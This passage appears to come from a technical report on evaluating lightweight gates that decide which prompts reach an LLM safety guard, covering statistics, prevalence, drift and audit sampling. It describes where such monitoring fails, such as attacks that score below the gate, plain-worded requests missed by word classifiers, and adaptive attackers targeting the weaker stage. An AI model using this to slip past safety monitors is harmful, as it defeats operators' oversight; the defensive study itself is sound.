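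Either way, evaluators should make the choice before they see the results. The Gemini team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. This moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from eighth place to first and one of the probes from first to seventh. The team disclosed the change and published both rankings. The change was sensible, because the probe that won with the lower weight missed 17.6% of short attack prompts, but it shows that the weights can easily decide which detector wins.

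A recall limit is better for ranking gates because it doesn't require people to agree on prices. Prices are more useful for deciding whether to use a gate at all.

### Reweighting to the expected prevalence

In *GATE AI*, a security vendor's benchmark with 12,111 samples, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report that flagging every sample would give an F1 of 84.4%. This implies about 73% of the samples are attacks, far more than in live traffic.

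Reweighting corrects for this by counting each attack as a fraction of a prompt. The weight for each class, attack or benign, is its expected share of traffic divided by its share of the test. Adjusting the LLaMA Guard stream from 4.2% attacks to 0.1% gives each attack a weight of 0.024 and each benign prompt a weight of 1.043. Recall, retained recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but the precision of the hybrid with CPD falls from 81% to about 9%.

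The same adjustment works for a priced comparison. Marwah and colleagues give a version of their cost score that uses error rates and prevalence. Adding a term for guard calls gives the expected cost per prompt:

(1 − π) × FPR × a + π × (1 − recall) × m + (1 − s) × g

Here π is the expected prevalence, FPR is the hybrid's false-positive rate, and a, m and g are the costs of a false alarm, a missed attack and a guard call. The calls saved, s, must also be recalculated for the new prevalence.

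Reweighting changes only the proportions of prompts, so an unusual benign sample remains unusual. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set a probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign sessions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. An operator who knows the mix of traffic can measure each kind separately and weight the results by each kind's share.

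Small samples are a particular problem after reweighting, because even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms when there are so many benign prompts. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million benign sessions.

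### A gap of seven attacks

When placed in front of LLaMA Guard 1, CPD has a published recall of 0.82 and windowed perplexity has 0.83. On 724 attacks, a difference of 0.01 is about seven attacks, but because of rounding the actual gap could be as small as two (597 and 599 caught) or as large as 13 (591 and 604).

Even if the difference is exactly seven attacks, the totals don't show how strong the evidence is. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of attacks gives a 95% confidence interval from 21 fewer to 35 more attacks caught with windowed perplexity. But both gates ran on the same attacks, so a paired comparison can be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing whenever possible, because some prompts are hard for every system and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the per-prompt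 differences, divided by the square root of the number of prompts (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, 2025).

The difference between the two hybrids depends only on the attacks that one gate loses and the other doesn't. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report how many there were. The table shows three possibilities, each with CPD losing 21 of the guard's detections and windowed perplexity losing 14.

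| Lost by both | Lost only by CPD | Lost only by windowed perplexity | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 0 | 2 to 12 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | −2 to 16 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 21 | 14 | −5 to 19 | 0.31 |

The p-value, from the exact McNemar test, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each attack lost by only one gate were equally likely to be lost by either. The same published totals could be fairly good evidence of a difference or almost none.

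The intervals use a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points. The test set has 724 attacks, but only 7 to 35 of them affect the comparison, so the exact test is safer. A small test set can still show a clear difference if the results are lopsided enough. On 117 difficult pages in *WebOverlay*, the small model and the large one that trained it disagreed on 15, and the small model was right on 14 of those, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

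An operator can bootstrap the difference between two gates in calls saved, F1 or total cost by drawing prompts at random with replacement, recalculating the difference, and repeating this thousands of times. Related prompts, such as one malicious request with five different suffixes, aren't independent, so the operator should draw them as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way, and cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

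Comparing many gates also requires a correction for the number of comparisons, because a few differences will look significant by chance. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) applied such a correction to 36 comparisons on each of its benchmarks. To show that two gates are equally good, the whole confidence interval for their difference has to fall within a margin set in advance, for example ten attacks either way. A large p-value doesn't show this. None of the three intervals in the table would fall within that margin.

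Goehausen and Sousa couldn't make paired comparisons because they took their competitors' scores from published sources. Instead, they matched their detector's false-positive rate to each competitor's and called a result "within noise" if the competitor's score fell inside their detector's confidence interval. Matching the rates is better than comparing scores at unknown thresholds, but the noise test leaves out the uncertainty in the competitor's score.

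### Metrics for low false-positive rates

AUROC averages a detector's recall over every possible false-positive rate, including rates no operator would accept. Alfano and colleagues also report a partial AUROC that covers only rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The two measures gave different rankings on a set of 1,750 cybersecurity requests. Their probe had the highest full AUROC (0.962), but its partial AUROC (0.867) was lower than those of all three language models they tested (0.877 to 0.893).

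Cunningham and colleagues put their range of false-positive rates, 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so half of the score comes from rates below 1%. On a linear scale up to 10%, a tenth of the score would come from those rates. They chose a range because recall at a single rate was too noisy.

These metrics suit a gate that escalates only a few percent of benign prompts, such as Anthropic's production probe. They are of little use for CPD in front of LLaMA Guard 1, where the gate escalated more than half of the benign prompts. The range should match the number of calls the guard can handle. Unlike retained recall, these metrics also penalize a gate for skipping attacks the guard would miss anyway. They help narrow down a list of gates, but the final choice should depend on the curve for the whole hybrid.

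### What a report should include

- the number of attacks and benign prompts, and where they came from
- the unrounded counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, for guard-only and for each hybrid
- the number of attacks and the number of benign prompts that each gate skipped
- the full curve of calls saved against retained recall, or at least the calls saved at two or three recall limits, with the hybrid's false-positive rate at each
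- the gate's cost per prompt, and the share of the guard's bill that it saves
- the calls saved and precision at the expected prevalence
- for each pair of gates, the number of attacks lost by only one of them, with a confidence interval for the difference
- how the thresholds were chosen, and on which prompts

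## Testing the gate on changed traffic and against attackers

A curve of calls saved against retained recall shows how a gate performs on one test set. After deployment, users send new languages and longer documents, and attackers try wording that nobody had seen when the operator chose the threshold. Extra false alarms from the gate mostly add guard calls, but attacks that the gate misses never reach the guard.

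Suppose a gate escalates 95% of familiar attacks but only 60% of a new kind, and the guard catches 90% of the attacks it receives. The hybrid then catches 86% of the familiar attacks and 54% of the new ones. A perfect guard would raise the share of new attacks caught only to 60%.

### Text classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built GuardChain, a three-stage system, in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* A list of text patterns first settles the obvious cases. LightGBM, a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, then estimates the probability of an attack from the words and character sequences in the prompt. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and sends the rest to the guard, a 130-million-parameter language model called Mamba-130M. A basic gate using LightGBM with a threshold of 0.35 would also let through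 any attack that scores below 0.35.

The team built three tests from nine public collections of prompts. In the familiar test, the training and test prompts come from all nine. In the unfamiliar test, the training prompts come from four collections and the test prompts from the other five. The disturbed test repeats the familiar one with altered spelling and characters. Attacks make up 53% of the familiar and disturbed tests but 97% of the unfamiliar one, which has 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts.

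| Detector | Cost per million prompts | F1, familiar | F1, disturbed | F1, unfamiliar | Recall, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a simpler word-based classifier) | $0.17 | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.424 | 0.270 |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 | 0.260 |
| Mamba-130M | $6.80 | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | $7.68 | 0.963 | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.479 |
| Gemma-2-2B | $13.54 | 0.974 | 0.687 | 0.795 | 0.665 |
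| Flagging everything | – | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

On familiar prompts, the word-based classifiers matched language models that cost many times more, but they missed almost three-quarters of the attacks among unfamiliar prompts. This is probably because the four training collections contain mostly elaborate jailbreak prompts, while the other five contain mostly harmful requests in plain words. LightGBM had learned the wording of jailbreaks, and words absent from its training data did not affect its predictions.

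The F1 scores in the unfamiliar test mean little by themselves, since flagging every prompt gives 0.985. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.984 even though it flagged all 100 benign prompts, and Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of them. Mamba's recall may also be inflated, because the team used a single Mamba model for all three tests and its training may have included prompts from the five held-out collections. Gemma's F1 on this test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when its training data covered those collections.

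The patterns and LightGBM together cleared 2,307 of the unfamiliar attacks, or 72%. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as confident mistakes that never reached Mamba, but by their own counts GuardChain escalated and caught 397 of them, leaving 1,910 missed. Mamba alone misses about 80 attacks in the whole test, so at least 1,830 of the 1,910 must have skipped it. GuardChain therefore never escalated 57% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks.

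That is still a very bad result for a gate. GuardChain sent 20.3% of the inputs to Mamba, which raised recall from 28% to 40% and F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. Narrowing the uncertainty band to 0.45–0.55 lowered F1 to 0.478. On familiar prompts, the width of the band made almost no difference, so an operator who tuned it there would have had no reason to choose the wider band, which sends more prompts to Mamba.

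GuardChain's savings on the unfamiliar test were also modest. Majhi and colleagues put its cost at $3.58 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for running Mamba on everything, a saving of 47%. Their figure seems to leave out the cost of running LightGBM on the escalated prompts. Including it raises the total to $4.15 (2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80) and reduces the saving to 39%. GuardChain was also slower, taking 43 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24 for Mamba alone. All the costs are rough because the team timed prompts one at a time on its own machines but used rental prices for different machines.

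An early stage can lower F1 even on familiar prompts. LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968 on these prompts. With the text patterns in front of it, F1 fell to 0.909, probably because the patterns classified 18% of the prompts and got some of them wrong. Adding Mamba at the end raised F1 only to 0.911, since just 1.9% of prompts reached it.

The good results on disturbed text may not carry over either. In an appendix, the same kind of LightGBM classifier has an F1 of 0.35 on the disturbed prompts, and Majhi and colleagues don't explain the difference from 0.948. The classifier that scored 0.948 may have been trained on disturbed text, and the one that scored 0.35 on clean text from all nine collections. That would also explain why LightGBM has an F1 of 0.99 on the "unfamiliar" test in the appendix. If so, the classifier works well on disturbed text only when it has been trained on similar text.

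### The entropy gate on attack programs left out of the tuning

CPD, the entropy gate, doesn't learn from attacks, so its threshold is the main thing that can go out of date. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this by leaving out one attack program at a time. They chose the threshold using the other programs' attacks and the benign prompts, then applied it to the omitted program. They repeated the test with three, four and five programs on all six chat models.

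CPD's average F1 was 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47 in the three versions, compared with 0.81 in the ordinary balanced test. Windowed perplexity did slightly better, at 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48. With the more sensitive setting of k = −0.5, CPD led by 0.02 to 0.03.

Most of this drop comes from the lower share of attacks. A single program supplies only 100 to 312 attacks, apparently alongside all 1,012 benign prompts from the balanced test. The table below changes only the number of attacks. It keeps recall at 84% and the false-positive rate at 29%, CPD's rates in the paper's smaller experiment with benign prompts of matched perplexity.

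| Attacks in the test | Prevalence | F1 at the same detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,012 (balanced test) | 50% | 0.79 |
| 312 (AdvPrompter) | 24% | 0.60 |
| 200 (GCG, AutoDAN or AutoDAN-HGA) | 17% | 0.51 |
| 100 (BEAST) | 9% | 0.35 |

The average over the five programs is 0.50, close to the reported 0.47. The calculation gives 0.54 for three programs (0.49 reported) and 0.49 for four (0.45 reported). The transferred threshold therefore seems to account for only 0.03 to 0.05 of a drop of about 0.3. Some of that 0.03 to 0.05 may come from prevalence, because the threshold that gives the best F1 on a nearly balanced set is too low when attacks are rarer.

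The measure that matters for a gate is the share of left-out attacks that still reach the guard, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues report only F1 and AUROC. AUROC stayed near 0.9, so CPD still ranked most new attacks above most benign prompts. But if one program's attacks all scored slightly lower than the others, they could fall below a fixed threshold even with a good AUROC. The test also covers only new programs of a known kind, since all five append an optimized suffix. CPD is weaker against harmful requests in ordinary words.

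### Settings chosen with hindsight

CPD's lost lead is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the test itself to choose the block length for windowed perplexity. For each model and each left-out program, they reported whichever of five lengths gave the best F1. An operator facing a new attack can't choose the length that way.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much this kind of hindsight matters for safety routers. These routers choose which language model will answer a request, so the results don't apply directly to gates. Routers are usually compared with the best single model, which some researchers pick by its test results. Bhatti and Vaddina compared picking it that way with picking it on training data, using recorded answers from 44 models to 393 requests.

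When the requests were split at random, picking the single model with hindsight instead of on training data lowered its rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. When whole categories of harm were held out, it lowered the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points. With two models available and whole categories held out, the router gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time, less often than the model picked on training data (23.0%) but more often than the one picked with hindsight (18.7%).

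The same precautions make sense for gates. To test a gate on changed traffic, evaluators should hold out whole attack programs, topics or languages, because a random split puts prompts closely related to every test prompt into the tuning data. They should also choose every setting, including the rival gate's, without looking at the test data.

### Savings that rise as a cascade fails

A rise in calls saved can be a sign that the gate is failing. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) studies a cascade that sorts small pictures into ten categories. A small network classifies the pictures it is confident about and passes the others to a large one. On clean pictures, the cascade was right 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the large network alone, and running it produced about 40% less carbon dioxide than running the large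 network alone.

The team then ran sequences of gradually degraded pictures through the cascade. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%, and the share of pictures deferred to the large network fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, because the small network had become less accurate without becoming less confident. An operator tracking only compute use would have seen an improvement. The cascade's answers also changed less often from one picture to the next, so a stability check would have looked reassuring too.

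Mitra and colleagues found two further problems when they degraded pictures in a single step. Under mild noise, the large network was still right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, but the small network's confidence had become a poor guide to which pictures to defer. On a harder task with 100 categories, severe noise made both networks very inaccurate, so deferring more pictures would have been a waste. An operator whose hybrid starts to miss attacks needs to know which problem has occurred, because lowering the threshold helps if the guard still recognizes the attacks but does almost nothing otherwise.

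These are image classifiers, and their cascade defers uncertain cases instead of high-scoring ones, so the numbers don't predict how a prompt gate will behave. But the basic mechanism is the same, in that anything that lowers the gate's scores saves guard calls, whether or not the prompts have become safer.

### Attackers who aim at the gate

Nobody designed the attacks in these tests to get past the gate. An attacker who knows that a service has two stages may target the weaker one, because a prompt that the gate lets through never reaches the guard. Cunningham and colleagues, who tested lightweight first stages in 2025, warned that even a slightly worse first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage if attacks on it are easier to find. Their two-stage systems sometimes did better than the large classifier alone, but they note that this gain on fixed test data may not make the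 systems more robust against attackers who adapt.

CPD has the same untested weakness. Some suffixes in the LLaMA Guard test were optimized against the guard, but none were optimized against CPD. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect attackers to adapt, and recommend using CPD as a first-stage signal alongside a semantic classifier, not as the only basis for a decision.

Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its operator's behalf, is the best available test of a gate against attackers. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a long run of failures is harder to interpret because the attempts aren't a random sample of what future attackers will do. The testers may share the same few ideas, and one new idea can succeed on the first try and keep working. Red-teaming of Anthropic's probe system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That is evidence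 of how much effort an attack took, but it doesn't give the probability that the next attacker will succeed.

Testers should know about the gate and attack the complete system, since testing the guard alone leaves out the easier target. It also helps to run the guard on every prompt during the test, including those the gate clears, and to store the results from both. The gate is the weak point if the guard flags most of the successful attacks, but removing the gate wouldn't help if the guard clears them too.

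### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest response is to lower the gate's threshold. This recovers attacks that score just below the old threshold, and the operator can calculate in advance how many extra guard calls it will require. It does much less for attacks that score far below the threshold. In GuardChain's appendix test on disturbed text, widening the range of scores treated as uncertain raised the escalation rate from 3.6% to 34.4%, but F1 rose from 0.35 to only 0.65.

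Another suggestion is to choose a gate whose errors differ from the guard's. That helps remove false alarms, but under the basic rule it lets more attacks through, because the hybrid misses any attack that either detector misses. An attacker can also look for separate weaknesses in the two detectors.

Different errors are more useful when they are between two gates and the guard is called if either one flags the prompt. If one gate misses 10% of attacks, the other misses 15% and they have no misses in common, every attack reaches the guard. Real detectors will share some misses, but their errors can still differ a lot. On GuardChain's familiar test, only 23% of the errors made by the SVM and Mamba overlapped. But false alarms also add up, so two gates that each escalate 10% of benign prompts could together escalate up to 20%.

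An operator can also send a random share of the skipped prompts to the guard. An attacker can't avoid this by lowering the gate's score, as long as the choice is unpredictable. If 5% of skipped prompts are sent and the guard catches 85% of attacks, an attack that gets past the gate has only about a 4% chance of being flagged. Someone who makes 50 such attempts has an 89% chance of being flagged at least once, if the attempts are different enough for the guard's results to be independent. Random checks therefore do little against one well-prepared prompt, but they can expose an account that is searching for a way through. On the LLaMA Guard 1 stream, checking 5% would have added about 365 guard calls and reduced the calls saved from 42.2% to 40.1%.

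Checking the main model's answer gives the system another chance to stop an attack that the gate skipped. It also ignores attempts that the main model refused, which do no direct harm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that prompts make up the vast majority of the text their systems process, so a classifier that reads only answers has much less to read than one that reads only prompts. But it can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless without its prompt. The check also has to run on every answer, because if it ran only when the gate fired, it would skip the same attacks.

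### Why the logs can't show what the gate missed

If an operator counts attacks only among escalated prompts, every attack counted will have reached the guard. The gate will then appear to have 100% recall, however many attacks it failed to escalate.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, only after a positive screening test, so they rarely learn whether people who tested negative have the disease. In *Biometrics* in 1983, Begg and Greenes explained that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy. They showed how to correct the estimates using assumptions about how doctors select patients for verification.

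*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these patients have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Applying the biopsied patients' cancer rates to everyone with the same scan result gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and about 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

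The correction is simpler for a gate if reviewers check every escalated prompt and a random sample of the skipped ones:

gate recall ≈ E / (E + N × x/n)

Here E is the number of attacks among the escalated prompts, N is the number of skipped prompts, n is how many of those the reviewers checked, and x is how many attacks they found. The sample has to be random, because user complaints or abuse reports would turn up only the attacks that somebody noticed.

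The formula's weakness is that it depends on x, which is usually tiny. In the cancer example, finding two cancers among the 40 biopsied patients instead of five would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few missed cases. A study of a good gate will always find few, so the operator needs a large sample and should report a range.

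### How many skipped prompts to review

If reviewers find no attacks in 3,000 randomly chosen skipped prompts, the operator can say with 95% confidence that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of all skipped prompts. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of drawing 3,000 benign prompts is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. In general, when a sample contains no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about three divided by the sample size.

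In the LLaMA Guard 1 test, the 7,301 prompts that CPD skipped contained between about 21 and 130 attacks, or 0.3% to 1.8%. A random sample of 500 would contain one to nine of them on average. If reviewers found three, they would estimate 44 attacks in total, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 127, which hardly narrows the range. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 9 attacks if the total were 21 and about 53 if it were 130, a large enough difference to tell a good gate from a poor one.

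When attacks are rare, a limit of 0.1% on the share of attacks among skipped prompts is much too loose. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks that the guard would catch, and the gate skips 900,000 prompts. The gate could lose almost 900 of those attacks and still meet the limit. To show that it loses at most 50 (5%), the operator needs a sample of about 54,000 skipped prompts that contains none of these attacks. Even a gate that loses only 2% would fail this test about 70% of the time, because such a sample would contain 1.2 attacks on average.

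People can't regularly read 54,000 prompts, but the guard could process them in just under an hour at 64 milliseconds each. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 540 benign prompts, which reviewers could check by hand. The operator can use the prompts it already escalates at random as the sample. The guard's verdicts are enough to estimate retained recall, which counts only attacks the guard would catch. To find attacks that both detectors miss, people or a stronger model have to read a smaller sample of prompts that the guard cleared.

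Reviewing mostly the prompts that scored just below the threshold would have missed GuardChain's worst failures, which received confident benign scores. Cronin and Vickers simulated a similar policy, in which patients with higher test results were more likely to have the definitive examination. With 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had that examination, the corrected AUROC usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86, although the true value was 0.75. An operator can review extra prompts near the threshold, but also needs to review a good number of the lowest-scoring prompts and weight each group by its share of the skipped prompts.

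Models that predict when a guard is wrong may help to choose the extra prompts for review. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests such models on datasets they weren't trained on. The most consistent methods predicted the guard's correctness 10 to 26 percentage points better than always trusting the guard. A method that needs less compute gained 14 points with IBM's Granite Guardian but only 1 point with the more accurate GPT-OSS. These predictions may fail on the same new attacks as the gate, so they can't replace the random sample.

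### Drift in benign traffic and when to recalibrate

Changes in harmless traffic usually affect the cost of guard calls first. Suppose a gate escalates 10% of benign prompts. The service then opens in a new country, where prompts in the local language make up a fifth of all benign traffic, and the gate escalates 60% of them. The overall escalation rate for benign prompts doubles to 20%. If the operator lowers that rate by raising the threshold for everyone, the gate will miss more attacks in the original language, even though traffic in that language hasn't changed. Separate thresholds for each language avoid this, if the operator has enough attacks in each language to test them.

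Language is a problem for gates based on next-token probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left Swahili and Finnish prompts out of their experiment with less predictable benign text, but an operator with Finnish users can't exclude Finnish prompts. The way the model splits those two languages into tokens had given extreme results. The two researchers recommend recalibrating periodically and checking false-positive rates for each language and subject.

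They also repeated the balanced test with benign prompts whose perplexity was two and three times the original. CPD's average F1 stayed at 0.81 to 0.82, while windowed perplexity's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. But they chose new thresholds each time, so, as they acknowledge, this doesn't test a fixed threshold on changing traffic. The result suggests that CPD can work on such traffic after recalibration, but an operator who never recalibrates could see a large change in the number of guard calls.

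Longer documents can cause a similar drift. They can raise the scores of a gate that uses a running sum and hide short attacks from one that averages over the whole prompt. The operator should track the escalation rate by prompt length as well as by language, because the overall rate can stay at 10% while one group's rate rises and another's falls.

Even small changes in the escalation rate are easy to detect on a busy service. With 10,000 prompts a day and a normal escalation rate of 10%, random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so a day at 12% is very unlikely to be chance. Traffic also varies between weekdays and weekends, so it is best to compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks. To detect slower changes, the operator can run a CUSUM test on the daily rates, the same test that CPD uses within a prompt.

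| Change | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations rise, but the number the guard flags doesn't | Benign prompts score higher | Find the language, length or product responsible and recalibrate for it |
| Escalations fall | Benign prompts score lower, or the gate has stopped recognizing some attacks | Review more skipped prompts before counting the saving |
| The guard flags more of the randomly escalated prompts | The gate skips more attacks, or the guard raises more false alarms | Have people check the flags, then lower the threshold or retrain the gate if they are attacks |
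| The guard flags more of the prompts that the gate fired on | More attacks, or a change in the guard | Have people check a sample of the flags |

The operator should recalibrate the gate after some changes without waiting for a signal, such as after a new version of the guard or a launch in a new language. The same applies to a new main model or system prompt if the gate uses the main model's probabilities or activations. After each change, the operator can rerun a set of known attacks to check that the gate still escalates them. The operator should add every attack that an audit or a red team finds, because rerunning only the old attacks can reveal changes in the gate but not new methods of attack.

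Recalibrating only on recent logs would reintroduce verification bias. The log contains the attacks that the current gate escalated, so a threshold chosen to keep 95% of them doesn't account for attacks the gate already skips. If the operator recalibrates this way every month and the gate loses 5% of the remaining attacks each time, after a year it will escalate only about 54% of the original kinds of attack, even though the measured rate is 95% every month. The new threshold has to be based on attacks collected independently of the gate and those found in the random sample of skipped prompts.
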